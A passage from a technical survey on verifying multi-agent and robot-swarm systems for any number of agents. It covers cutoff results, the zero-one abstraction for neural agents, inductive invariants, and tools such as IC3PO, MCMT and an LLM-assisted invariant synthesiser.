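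Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020) point out in *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols Is Easy* that a small change to the question can make it much harder to answer. Deciding whether at least one agent can be in a given state takes polynomial time, but deciding whether exactly one agent can be there is as hard as reachability in Petri nets, a standard model of systems that produce and consume countable items. Petri net reachability is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

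Pairwise meetings among identical agents also cannot guarantee mutual exclusion. If a group of n agents can get one agent into the aisle, a group of 2n can split into two halves that never meet, and each half can get an agent in at the same time. Preventing this requires something that breaks the symmetry. The single token did this in the ring, and in rendezvous networks it is usually done by a leader, one special agent with its own template.

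### Multi-agent systems and robot swarms

Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio brought cutoffs to multi-agent systems in artificial intelligence, where properties often concern what agents know as well as what they do. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every state of the whole system compatible with the agent's local state.

In Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent either moves alone or takes a step in which everyone takes part. The cutoff is k, the number of agents the property mentions. The proof shows that a system of k agents and any larger system of n agents can simulate each other. It turns a run of n agents into a run of k by deleting the extra agents and making the others wait whenever a deleted one would have moved alone. It turns a run of k agents into a run of n by making every extra agent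 copy each of agent 1's solo moves right after it happens. The extra agents are then in the same state as agent 1 when a step requires everyone, so they can take part.

In one example, robots each drive along a separate track and should stop in a goal region, which is position 2, 3 or 4. A robot's sensor can be off by one, so the robot halts as soon as the reading is 3 or more. The earliest it can halt is position 2, where the reading may already be 3, and the latest is position 4, where the reading is at least 3. Every robot therefore stops in the goal region. The tool MCMAS-P proved for any number of robots that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region. This property mentions two robots, so checking a system of two was enough, and that took less than 0.1 seconds. An ordinary check of 90 robots did not finish building the model within an hour. The proof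 relies on the robots interacting very little. They wait for one another between steps but cannot interfere with each other.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, allow more interaction by letting each agent also exchange information with a shared environment, which may react to how many agents have contacted it. Their method keeps the m agents that the property mentions and replaces all the others with one abstract agent. The abstract agent's state records which local states the replaced agents occupy, but not how many are in each. So when a replaced agent leaves a local state, the abstraction allows both the case where others remain there and the case where the state is now empty.

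Every real swarm with more than m agents behaves in a way the abstract system allows, so if the abstract system satisfies the property, all these swarms do too. If it does not, the failure may be an artifact of the abstraction, which can let three agents leave a local state that really holds only two.

In that case the tool looks for a cutoff. For c = m + 1, m + 2 and so on, it tests whether a real swarm of c agents can reproduce everything that the abstract system with c − 1 real agents can do. The test must also rule out blocking, where one extra agent in the wrong state prevents a step that involves everyone. If c passes, it is a cutoff in a stronger sense than before, because the answer, whether yes or no, is the same for the swarm of c agents and every larger swarm. The search may never end, because some swarms have no such c.

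Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the alpha algorithm, a set of simple rules meant to keep a swarm together. A robot that loses contact with the others turns around, and one that regains contact turns 90 degrees at random. They asked whether each robot knows that it will be connected again and again, forever. The robots moved on a 5 × 5 grid whose edges wrap around. MCMAS-P found a cutoff of 3 in about nine minutes. The property holds with two robots but fails with one and with three. Because the cutoff is 3, it also fails with every larger number. In the failing case with three, two robots set off east together and stay in contact. The third sets off west, finds itself alone, turns around and follows the pair at the same speed without ever catching up.

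The result covers any number of robots but only this grid, and the model has no collision avoidance. An ordinary check took 197 seconds with five robots and timed out with seven.

Kouvaros (2015), in *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*, reports further experiments with MCMAS-P on mutual exclusion, protocols that keep processors' caches consistent, and swarms that forage or gather in one place. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, consider protocols in which agents try to agree on an opinion, and build a finite abstract model that covers swarms of any size.

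Many swarm algorithms make random choices, and much less is available for these. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022), Lomuscio and Pirovano wrote that they knew of no cutoff results for stochastic systems. They instead extended counter abstraction to probabilities, which gives a procedure that can settle some cases but not others.

### Properties that need enough agents

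Some properties hold only in large enough groups; for example, three robots may be too few to cover a field that thirty cover easily. An emergence threshold is a group size at and above which a property always holds. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio define the problem of deciding whether a swarm has an emergent property and give a procedure that always answers it correctly for their model. They demonstrate the procedure on the beta algorithm, another method for keeping robots together.

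When a swarm has a cutoff c in the stronger sense, the threshold is easy to find. If the property holds at c, it holds at every larger size, and we can check c − 1, c − 2 and so on until it fails. The size just above that first failure is the smallest threshold. If the property fails at c, there is no threshold. The alpha algorithm has none for connectedness, even though the property holds with two robots. A threshold also matters during operation, because a swarm certified for 20 or more robots loses its guarantee if a breakdown leaves 19.

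Some systems have no cutoff. Suppose agents can finish only in pairs, when two unfinished agents meet. All of them can finish exactly when their number is even, so whether they can all finish changes with each added agent, however large the system.

Horn and Sangnier asked whether a program can tell these cases apart. Given the rules of a rendezvous network, the program must decide whether there is a size B such that, for every n ≥ B, n agents can all get from the initial state to a given final state. They call B a "cut-off", but in this report's terms it is an emergence threshold. One successful run at each size is enough, even if other runs fail.

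In a system without a leader, if n agents can all finish and n + 1 agents can too, then every crowd of n² or more can. Dividing the crowd's size by n gives a quotient q and a remainder r smaller than n. Since q is at least n, the crowd can split into r groups of n + 1 and q − r groups of n, and each group can finish separately. For example, if five agents can finish and six can, then every crowd of 25 or more can. A crowd of 28 splits into three groups of six and two of five. This argument fails for systems with a leader, because only one of the groups can have the leader.

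The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a threshold exists. In a symmetric network, any agent that can request a particular rendezvous can also accept it from the same state.

| Network | Horn and Sangnier | Balasubramanian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, any rules | decidable, non-elementary | the same |
| Leader, symmetric rules | PSPACE (polynomial memory) | NP-complete |
| No leader, any rules | EXPSPACE (exponential memory) | P-complete (polynomial time) |
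| No leader, symmetric rules | NP | NC (fast on parallel computers) |

For leaderless networks, the improvement from exponential memory to polynomial time comes from letting a rendezvous happen a fractional number of times, such as one third of a time. Balasubramanian and colleagues use this to reduce part of the problem to solving linear equations and inequalities. Multiplying the whole crowd by a large enough number then removes the fractions and gives a run of real agents. They also show that if a threshold exists, the smallest one is at most exponential in the size of the protocol, so trying sizes one by one could still take far too long.

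### What these proofs rely on

All these arguments depend on the agents being identical. In the 2013 proof, an extra agent can copy agent 1 only because both follow the same template. The ring proof needs to cover only pairs that include process 0 because every position is alike. A few special agents are acceptable if their number is fixed, although they can make the problem much harder, as the leader in a rendezvous network does.

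Anonymity means agents do not act on names or serial numbers. If robot 17 behaved differently because of its number, no system of four robots could reproduce its behavior. Properties are similarly restricted to statements about every agent or every pair of agents, and the number of agents they refer to at once stays fixed as the population grows.

Processes need finitely many local states mainly for the final check. Aminof and colleagues note that the token-ring cutoffs hold even for processes with infinitely many states, but a model checker can exhaustively search the systems up to size c only if they are finite. Counter abstraction needs finiteness earlier because it keeps one counter per local state. A neural policy that reads real-valued positions does not meet the finiteness condition as it stands.

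The last condition is restricted communication. In every class with a cutoff in this section, agents can communicate only through a blank token, a common step that all agents take, or an environment that counts only up to a fixed number. Once agents can send even one bit around a ring, checking a small system no longer settles all larger ones.

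## Any number of neural agents: the zero-one abstraction

The cutoff methods of Kouvaros and Lomuscio cover any number of agents, but only if the agents follow hand-written rules. Existing verification tools for neural agents require the number of agents to be fixed in advance. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) combines the two approaches. Its agents are called "neural-symbolic" because they perceive the world through a neural network and then choose an action by an ordinary rule. For properties with a deadline, such as "after five steps both agents are alive", the method reduces verification for all population sizes to checks on a few systems of known size.

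### The agent template

In the template, each agent's local state consists of a private state, which holds facts such as the agent's remaining health, and a percept, which is the network's latest output.

The running example is a game about guarding a colony. In the version that Kouvaros and colleagues tested, an agent has between 0 and 4 health points, starts with 3, and dies at 0. An agent that guards loses 2 points. An agent that rests gains 1 point if some agent is guarding, but if nobody guards, every agent loses 3.

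Each step of the game goes as follows:

- Every agent picks an action that its rule allows. An agent whose percept is "willing to guard" may guard or rest, one whose percept is "can only rest" must rest, and a dead agent does nothing.
- All agents act at once, and their health changes accordingly.
- The network reads each agent's new state and produces its next percept.

The network determines only whether an agent is available for guard duty. The rule lets an available agent guard or not, so a proof has to consider both choices. This split between neural perception and rule-based action goes back to *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, which deals with a known number of agents.

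To allow any number of agents, the model restricts what they can learn about each other. An agent's next private state depends on its own state and action, the environment's action, and the set of actions that all the agents performed. If 3 agents guard and 97 rest, that set is {guard, rest}, the same as if one agent guarded and one rested. An agent can respond to someone guarding, but not to who guarded or how many did. The same restriction applies to the environment. An agent's network may read the agent's own local state and the environment's state, but not the states of other agents.

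### Properties with a deadline

A property in this framework begins "for every choice of m agents" and then describes what happens to them after a given number of steps, called the property's depth b. A universal property, such as a safety property, must hold in every run, while an existential property must hold in at least one. Because the agents are identical, checking agents 1 to m is enough, instead of checking every choice.

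The token-ring cutoffs exclude properties that count steps, because extra processes in a ring delay the token. Here all agents move at the same time, so adding agents doesn't delay the others, and properties may count steps. However, the logic excludes properties with no deadline, such as "no agent ever dies".

The reason is a theorem in Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*. Even for a single neural agent in a deterministic environment, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system will eventually reach a given kind of state. Like Esparza's proof, this one simulates a Turing machine, but it needs no long line of processes because two real numbers can store the whole tape. One number's decimal digits are the symbols to the left of the reading head, nearest first, and the other's are the symbols to its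 right.

Suppose the left number is 0.12, the head is on a 1, and the right number is 0.21. If the machine writes a 2 and moves right, the left number becomes (2 + 0.12)/10 = 0.212, the head is now on a 2, and the right number becomes 10 × 0.21 − 2 = 0.1. This arithmetic needs only piecewise-linear functions, which ReLU networks can compute exactly.

With a deadline, the system can make only b such updates, and the problem becomes decidable. It is still at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Akintunde and colleagues solve it by translating the network, the environment and the negated property into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A neuron x = ReLU(z), with z known to lie between l and u, becomes

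x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ uδ, x ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

where δ is either 0 or 1. Setting δ = 1 forces x = z, and setting δ = 0 forces x = 0. If a solver finds values that satisfy all the inequalities, they describe a run that violates the property. If no such values exist, the property holds.

### One agent that stands for the crowd

This translation still needs a fixed number of agents. Kouvaros and colleagues therefore build an abstract system that contains the m agents the property mentions, the environment, and a zero-one agent that represents all the other agents. Like the abstract agent in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's swarm method, the zero-one agent records which local states those other agents occupy, but not how many are in each.

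The zero-one agent's state is a nonempty set of local states, which at the start contains only the template's initial state. To act, it selects one or more allowed actions in each occupied local state. If it selects both "guard" and "rest" in a local state, some of the agents there guard while others rest. Everyone reacts to the set of all actions taken by the m ordinary agents and the crowd. The template's rules then give the result of each selected action, the network computes a percept for each result, and the set of all these results is the zero-one agent's new state.

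Suppose, for illustration, that the network marks agents with 3 or 4 points as willing to guard and other living agents as able only to rest. One possible run of the crowd is:

| Step | Health levels occupied | What the crowd does | Levels occupied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {3} | some guard, some rest | {1, 4} |
| 2 | {1, 4} | the 1s rest; some 4s guard, some rest | {2, 4} |
| 3 | {2, 4} | the 2s rest; some 4s guard, some rest | {2, 3, 4} |
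| 4 | {2, 3, 4} | the 2s rest; some 3s and 4s guard, some rest | {1, 2, 3, 4} |

In step 2, agents that rested with 1 point and agents that guarded with 4 points all end up with 2 points, so one entry covers both groups.

### Why a few checks settle every size

The proof uses simulation again, but now the two systems must match step for step, and only for b steps. Matching means that the same facts hold of the m agents in both systems. Kouvaros and colleagues prove three theorems:

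- The abstract system can reproduce every run of a real system with m + 1 or more agents, for any number of steps.
- For every b, some real system is large enough to reproduce the first b steps of every run of the abstract system.
- A real system can reproduce every run of a smaller one that has at least m agents.

The abstract system can reproduce any real run if the first m agents stay as they are and the zero-one agent takes on the set of states and actions of all the rest. The set of actions that everyone reacts to is unchanged, so the m agents behave as before.

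Conversely, agents can reproduce an abstract run only if there are enough of them. Five agents can reproduce all four steps in the table. First, one guards and four rest, which leaves health levels of 1, 4, 4, 4 and 4. Then one of the 4s guards, giving 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. In general, if an agent never has more than a actions to choose from, aᵇ agents are enough for b steps. When they split among at most a actions, at least aᵇ⁻¹ agents can take each one, and after b such splits at least one agent remains wherever the abstract run requires one. In the guarding game a is 2, so 32 agents in addition to the m are enough for five steps.

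A larger system can reproduce a smaller one because each extra agent can copy agent 1, which adds no new actions to the set. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2013 proof uses the same copying step.

The deadline matters only when a real system has to reproduce the abstract one. Suppose agents wait in a reserve that they may leave but never re-enter. The zero-one agent can have some leave and others stay at every step forever, but a real reserve of n agents can do this for at most n − 1 steps. In the swarm method of Kouvaros and Lomuscio, forgetting the counts could produce false alarms from runs like this. With a deadline, every run of the abstract system is a real run of some large enough population.

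The result for universal properties follows. If the property holds in the abstract system, no real system with more than m agents can violate it, because the abstract system would reproduce the violation. If it fails in the abstract system, some real system reproduces that failure. A system of exactly m agents has no crowd, so Kouvaros and colleagues check it separately:

the property holds at every size n ≥ m ⟺ it holds in the abstract system and in the real system with m agents

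The separate check is a precaution the theorems make unnecessary, because m + 1 agents can reproduce every run of m agents. A colony that is unsafe at one size is therefore unsafe at every larger size, as in rendezvous networks.

For existential properties, extra agents can only help. A different procedure looks for the smallest n such that the real system with n agents can reproduce b steps of the abstract one. If the property holds at n, it holds at every larger size, so n is an emergence threshold. If it fails at n, it fails in the abstract system too, and so at every size. To find out whether the property holds at all sizes, Kouvaros and colleagues check each size from m to n, although checking m would be enough, because larger systems can copy whatever m agents achieve.

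### What the guarding game showed

Kouvaros and colleagues trained the network by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in games with four agents that shared the same weights. The network takes one number, the agent's health, passes it through two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and estimates the value of resting and of guarding. For verification, they ran VENMAS on an ordinary desktop computer. VENMAS is a tool that generates mixed-integer programs like the one above.

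The existential property was that, for any two agents, some course of play leaves both alive. The threshold is a colony of two agents for two steps, and three agents for three, four and five steps.

Working through the game by hand explains these thresholds. With two agents, the first to guard drops to 1 point while the other rises to 4. The other then guards, leaving both with 2. In the third step, a guard would drop to 0, and if nobody guards, both die. Every other course of play kills one of them sooner, so no network could keep two agents alive for three steps. Three agents can take turns guarding, because each loses 2 points by guarding and regains them over two steps of rest. They can continue forever if the network marks agents with 3 or 4 points as willing, but the logic can only express survival up to a fixed step.

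Simulating the abstract system also took only two agents for two steps and three for the longer deadlines, far fewer than the general bound of 34, because the match has to preserve only whether the two agents are alive, not their exact health.

The table gives the time each check of the existential property took:

| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 s | 1.46 s | 5.49 s | 61.47 s |
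| 3 | 0.13 s | 0.30 s | 0.52 s | 133.28 s |
| 4 | 0.53 s | 1.19 s | 2.31 s | 4.28 s |
| 5 | 1.15 s | 3.41 s | 17.74 s | 95.83 s |
| 6 | 5.09 s | 17.58 s | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

The thresholds depend only on the first two rows. Kouvaros and colleagues ran the other cases to show how solving time grows when a tool checks one size after another. The growth is uneven (five steps took longer with three agents than with four), but with six agents the solver could no longer finish four steps within the hour.

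The universal property requires any two or three given agents to be alive after k steps, whatever the agents choose. It fails after a single step. All agents start willing to guard, but the rule allows each to rest. If they all rest, each loses its 3 points. The template fixes the first percept before the network has run, so this failure would occur with any network.

Checks of the abstract system with two ordinary agents took 0.66 seconds for one step and 20.59 seconds for five. With three, the same checks took 1.75 seconds and about 37 minutes. For three and six steps, the solver reached the one-hour limit with either number of agents. Because dead agents stay dead, the answer for those step counts must also be "no".

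The experiments therefore include no safety property that holds at every size. They show that a colony of three or more can survive for up to five steps, but not that it will.

### Which systems the method can handle

The theorems allow much richer perception than the game uses. In the experiments, the network's only input is the agent's own health, which has five possible values, so a table with five entries could replace the network. The experiments do not show whether the method remains practical when the network reads a camera image or a long list of sensor values. The translation also requires piecewise-linear networks, and Marzari and colleagues point out that the attention layers of transformers are not piecewise linear.

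Using sets of local states removes the dependence on n, but the number of possible sets, 2ᴸ − 1 for L local states, grows exponentially. The game has five health levels and three percepts, so it has 15 local states and 32,767 sets. Because the percept depends only on health, at most six of the 15 states can occur (one for each health level, and possibly a second at the starting level), which leaves at most 63 sets. For a robot that can be in any of 100 positions, there are about 10³⁰ sets. A solver need not list them all, but each occupied local state requires another copy of the network in the program, so the zero-one agent can need much more computation than an ordinary one.

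Because agents cannot count one another, the model also excludes GNNs that sum over an agent's neighbors.

Agents in this model also cannot guarantee mutual exclusion, as in rendezvous networks without a leader. An extra agent can copy agent 1 exactly, so if one robot can enter the aisle, a slightly larger fleet can have two in it at once. The model is better suited to checking whether a group as a whole keeps some task covered than to checking who may use a shared space.

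### Memory and properties without a deadline

Kouvaros and colleagues planned to address agents that move one at a time and properties about strategies next. Newer methods for neural agents handle other kinds of networks and properties, but only for a fixed number of agents. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) replaces each of N trained policies with a decision tree that imitates it, then checks the trees with a standard model checker. Trees that used only the raw observations reached just 78.2% accuracy, so the method first computes features such as the distance to the nearest neighbor. A proof about the trees does not cover situations in which a network acts differently from its tree. *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (Gutierrez, 2026) studies stable strategies in games between such agents and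 describes the field's formal foundations as still limited.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents the most relevant of these methods. It allows agents to have memory, for example through recurrent networks, and properties to use "always", "eventually" and "until" with no deadline. Without a deadline, the problem is undecidable, as it is for memoryless agents, so the procedures sometimes return "unknown".

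For deadlines, they first try a fast method that propagates a lower and an upper bound for each quantity from step to step. A small example of theirs shows where this loses precision. A recurrent network reads two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 at every step and keeps one number z in memory, which starts at 0:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z)

When bounded separately, y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2. The upper bound on z then rises by 1 at each step, so after three steps the bounds can no longer prove that z is at most 2. But z actually stays at 0, because y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs and y₁ is never larger than y₂. If the bounds are too loose, the tool switches to an exact mixed-integer program and uses the bounds to simplify it. For a simulated lunar lander over five steps, this combination took about 50 seconds, while an earlier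 method that unrolls the recurrent network took more than two hours.

To refute an "eventually" property, the tool searches for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, because such a run can repeat forever. To prove an "always" property, it searches for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all the starting states and that no step can leave. In the example, the states with z = 0 form such a set, which proves that z ≤ 2 always holds.

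Hosseini and colleagues used invariants to prove that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely. The proof applies to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics. Each check took less than 12 seconds. For a policy with a single layer of 32 neurons, two of the four checks timed out at 10,000 seconds.

They also tested teams of two and four agents that had to cover landmarks, this time with deadlines, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, which is 8 numbers in the smaller team and 16 in the larger. The two teams therefore need networks with different input layers, so a result for one cannot be applied to the other.

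Invariants could also remove the zero-one method's limit on the number of steps. The abstract system reproduces the runs of every real system with more than m agents, however long those runs are, so an invariant that excludes the abstract system's bad states would prove that all of these real systems are safe at every step.

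## Inductive invariants that hold for every size

A proof by inductive invariant requires checking only single steps, but it covers runs of any length. If the invariant is stated for every agent or every pair of agents, the same proof can also cover every population size, without a separate proof that small systems can simulate large ones.

A condition Inv is an inductive invariant if it meets three requirements:

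- Every starting state satisfies Inv.
- If a state satisfies Inv, so does every state that one step can produce from it.
- No bad state satisfies Inv.

Since every run starts inside Inv and no step leaves it, every reachable state satisfies Inv, so none is bad. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, note that the main difficulty is finding such a condition rather than checking it. For a distributed protocol, finding one often takes experts weeks or months.

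### Why a true property may not be inductive

In the first aisle design from the section on cutoffs, robots pass a token around a ring, and only the robot with the token may be in the aisle. The safety property, that no two robots are in the aisle together, is true at every size but is not inductive. It would hold in a state where robot 1 is in the aisle with a token and robot 2 is outside with a second token, but it would fail one step later, when robot 2 entered.

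No run ever reaches that state, because there is only one token. But the requirement about steps applies to every state that satisfies the condition, whether or not a run can reach it, and the safety property says nothing about tokens. The remedy is to strengthen it:

for all robots i ≠ j: i and j do not both hold a token

The invariant that at most one robot holds a token implies the safety property, since a robot in the aisle always holds a token. It is also inductive. Only a step in which a robot receives the token could break it. If the token is entering the ring for the first time, no other robot has one. Otherwise the receiver gets it from some robot k, which gives it up in the same step. Since k held a token before the step, no other robot did, so the receiver is the only holder afterward. This argument does not depend on the number of robots in the ring.

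*Formal Verification of Parameterized Systems based on Induction* (2025) calls such additions auxiliary invariants and describes finding them as the key to verifying systems of any size. Every safe system has at least one inductive invariant, the set of all its reachable states. But that set may have no short formula, and no algorithm can find a suitable condition for every safe system, since such an algorithm would contradict Apt and Kozen's undecidability result.

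### A line of vehicles

This kind of proof can include a neural policy. Suppose vehicles stand in a line and all distances are whole numbers. Each vehicle behind the leader sees only the gap g to the vehicle ahead and chooses a speed p(g) of 0, 1 or 2. The same neural network computes p for all of them. The leader may stand still or drive, but it never reverses. All vehicles move at once, and if the vehicle ahead has speed v, the next gap is

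g + v − p(g)

A gap of 0 or less is a crash. Suppose every gap is at least 1 at the start, and take "every gap is at least 1" as the candidate invariant. It holds in all starting states and excludes all crashes, so only the steps remain to be checked. The worst case is a stationary vehicle ahead, with v = 0. The network must therefore choose a speed of at most g − 1:

| Gap | Safe speeds | What to check |
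|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | p(1) = 0 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | p(2) ≤ 1 |
| 3 or more | 0, 1 or 2 | nothing, because 2 is the top speed |

Two evaluations of the network therefore prove safety for any number of vehicles and for runs of any length. It makes no difference how large the network is, since nobody has to analyze its weights. If either check fails, two vehicles are enough for a crash: a follower at that gap runs into a stationary leader. (If gaps could be any real number, there would be infinitely many inputs to check, which calls for the continuous-state certificates of the next section.)

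If the network also reads m, the average gap of the whole line, the invariant stays the same, but its proof requires p(1, m) = 0 and p(2, m) ≤ 1 for every m that can occur alongside a gap of that size. In a line with k gaps, m is a multiple of 1/k. Across lines of all lengths, m takes every fractional value above 1, so no finite number of evaluations can cover them all.

Suppose the network's only mistake is to drive forward at a gap of 1 when m is strictly between 1.40 and 1.45. Lines of up to seven vehicles are safe because they have at most six gaps, and no fraction with a denominator of 6 or less lies in that range. Eight vehicles have seven gaps. If four are 1 and three are 2, the average is 10/7, or about 1.43, and a vehicle can crash. A line of nine vehicles is safe again because no multiple of 1/8 lies in the range. Longer lines are a mix of safe and unsafe up to 21 vehicles, which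 is safe, and every line of 22 or more is unsafe.

An all-size proof is still possible if a verifier can handle whole ranges of inputs. Instead of evaluating the network twice, the verifier would have to prove that p(1, m) = 0 for all real m ≥ 1 and that p(2, m) ≤ 1 for all real m > 1. Ranges become less precise when the network reads several summaries of the line. For example, separate ranges for the average gap and the largest gap include an average of 5 with a largest gap of 3, which no line can have, and the proof could fail because of that input. A network that reads a fixed number of nearby gaps, each up to some maximum, avoids this problem because it has finitely many possible inputs.

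### Checking a candidate at every size

For more complicated systems, people use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver to check the steps. An SMT solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula or proves that there are none. Here it looks for a state that satisfies the candidate invariant and has a successor that violates it. If no such state exists at any size, the candidate passes.

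The solver can't list all states, because the number of agents isn't fixed. But if the candidate invariant only makes claims about every agent or every pair of agents, checking a few agents is enough. In the token ring, a counterexample involves at most four robots: the sender, the receiver, and the two that both hold a token after the step. If all the others are deleted, the candidate still holds before the step, because a statement that is true of every pair remains true when there are fewer pairs. So if a counterexample exists at any size, one exists with at most four robots. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) uses this kind of argument to prove that the solver can always answer the questions its method generates.

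The argument can fail for statements of the form "for every agent there is another that …", because the deletion may remove the agent that has to exist. Some tools therefore accept only protocols and invariants written in a decidable fragment of first-order logic, a restricted language in which the solver always reaches an answer. Ivy, which Oded Padon and colleagues presented in 2016, works this way. *On Symmetry and Quantification* (Goel and Sakallah, 2021) explains that Ivy draws a picture of the state that breaks the current candidate invariant and asks the user for an additional condition that excludes it. Cao and colleagues point out that common ways of modeling protocols fall outside the fragment, and that rewriting a protocol to fit can distort it.

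### Guessing from small instances

Other methods generate the candidate automatically from a small instance. Amir Pnueli and colleagues developed one such method, called invisible invariants, from 2001 on. A program computes the reachable states of the small instance, keeps only the information about one or two agents, and generalizes it to every agent or pair to form the candidate.

In the token ring of three robots, for example, each robot has three local states, so two robots have nine conceivable combinations. Only five of these occur in the seven reachable states. The missing four are exactly those in which both robots hold a token. Generalizing from robots 1 and 2 to every pair gives the strengthened invariant from above, without anyone having to think of it. Goel and Sakallah note that the method can fail when a proof needs a statement that some agent exists.

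Their tool, IC3PO, can produce both kinds of statement. It extends IC3, an algorithm that finds invariants for systems of a fixed size. IC3 looks for a state that satisfies its current conditions but can violate safety in one step, such as the state with two tokens. It then searches backward for states that could lead there. If the search reaches a starting state, the system is unsafe. Otherwise IC3 adds a clause, a short condition that excludes the state it found. It keeps one set of clauses for each number of steps from the start, and when two successive sets agree, that set is an inductive invariant.

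IC3PO generalizes each clause by symmetry. If a protocol's nodes are interchangeable, a clause that holds for node 1 must also hold for the others. IC3PO also uses the way a clause mentions the nodes to restate it for any number of them. If the clause mentions only some of the nodes, IC3PO turns it into a statement about every node. If it mentions all of them in the same role, IC3PO turns it into a statement about some node, so "node 1, node 2 or node 3 has failed" becomes "some node has failed".

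Goel and Sakallah illustrate this with a small voting protocol. Each node may vote once, for a single value. The protocol may decide on a value when all members of some quorum have voted for it, where quorums are sets of nodes and any two of them overlap. It must never decide on two different values. From an instance with three nodes, three quorums and three values, IC3PO derived two additional conditions:

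- No node has voted for two different values.
- For every decided value, there is a quorum whose members have all voted for it.

These invariants explain why the protocol is safe. If it decided on two values, a quorum would have voted for each, and some node in both quorums would have voted for both values, which the invariants rule out.

To test whether such conditions hold beyond the instance they came from, IC3PO checks that they are still inductive after adding one node and, separately, after adding one value. If either check fails, it starts again from a larger instance. Goel and Sakallah believe that passing both checks is enough for all sizes, but they have not proved it. IC3PO therefore also has the solver check the conditions for all sizes at once, even though the formula may lie outside the decidable fragment.

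IC3PO proved all 29 protocols in the evaluation safe, while three earlier tools proved 13, 14 and 23 within an hour each. On the voting protocol, it needed 192 solver queries, compared with 7,814 for one of those tools, which ignores symmetry. The method depends on components that can be swapped without changing the system's behavior. Vehicles in a line can't be swapped this way because their order matters, and Goel and Sakallah mostly left ordered components to future work.

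### Searching backward from the bad states

Felli and colleagues work on multi-agent systems like those of Kouvaros and Lomuscio, but their method needs no cutoff. It stores the population in arrays with no fixed length. One array might hold each robot's location and another whether it is still intact. Cell j of each array describes robot j. A rule takes the form "if there is a j such that robot j is at the start and the path to A is clear, robot j may move to A".

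The search begins with a formula for the bad states, such as "there is a robot at the target". It then computes a formula for the states that can reach a bad state in one step, then in two steps, and so on, adding each set to a collection. If the collection includes a starting state, the system is unsafe for some number of agents. If another step back adds no new states and the collection contains no starting state, the system is safe for every number of agents. The states outside the collection then form an inductive invariant, because they include all the starting states and no bad ones, and no step leads from them into the collection.

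The reliability of the answer depends on whether agents may stay idle. If they may, "safe" and "unsafe" are both always correct, and the search eventually finds a failure in every unsafe system. If every agent that can act must act, "safe" is still reliable, but "unsafe" may be a false alarm because the encoding can lose track of some agents. The search may run forever on a safe system, but Felli and colleagues prove that it always stops if agents may stay idle and no condition compares one agent's variables with another's. This result allows conditions such as "robots 1 and 2 are both at A" but not "robot 1 is wherever robot 2 is".

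The main example shows how much the rule about idling can matter. Any number of robots try to reach a target through one of two waypoints, and a cannon can block one waypoint while firing at the other. If every robot at the waypoint must take part in the "being hit" step, each blast destroys all of them and the cannon can hold off any number. If robots may sit out that step, a blast is guaranteed to destroy only one of them, so two robots that move together can get through.

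Felli and colleagues ran the model checker MCMT on a version of the cannon example in which the cannon follows no particular plan, and MCMT found a successful attack in 2.7 seconds. In a second example, any number of ordinary and priority trains share a tunnel, and signals control which trains may enter. MCMT proved in 6.7 seconds that two trains are never in the tunnel together. The computation grows with the number of templates rather than the number of agents. The cannon example required more than 800,000 solver calls with three kinds of robot and about four million with four.

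### Invariants proposed by language models

Large language models can suggest conditions that a symmetry rule would not produce, but a single wrong condition invalidates the whole invariant. Cao and colleagues show this with two-phase commit, a protocol in which computers vote on whether to carry out a transaction. Part of the safety property is that no computer aborts unless a certain flag is on. As with the tokens, the property isn't inductive. If a computer has received the order to abort but the flag is off, the property still holds, but the next step violates it.

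They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant and returned a counterexample after each failure. The model made 44 attempts before time ran out. Each attempt contained 13 to 26 conditions, many of them correct. A frequent mistake was the condition that an abort order goes out only if some computer did not vote yes, which overlooks a computer that votes yes and then crashes. The counterexamples did not identify the faulty condition, so the model kept switching between similar versions.

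IC3Syn, a tool by Cao and colleagues, gives the model smaller tasks. It runs the IC3 algorithm and, when it finds an offending state, prompts the model for 10 to 15 conditions that would exclude it. One model checker discards every suggestion that some reachable state violates, and another tests whether the remaining ones can be added to the invariant. With IC3Syn, the same model needed only two calls for two-phase commit, and the whole search took 171 seconds.

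The comparison covered 29 protocols, with a limit of ten minutes for most of them and two hours for the two hardest:

| Method | Protocols solved |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model | 27 |
| IC3PO | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23 |

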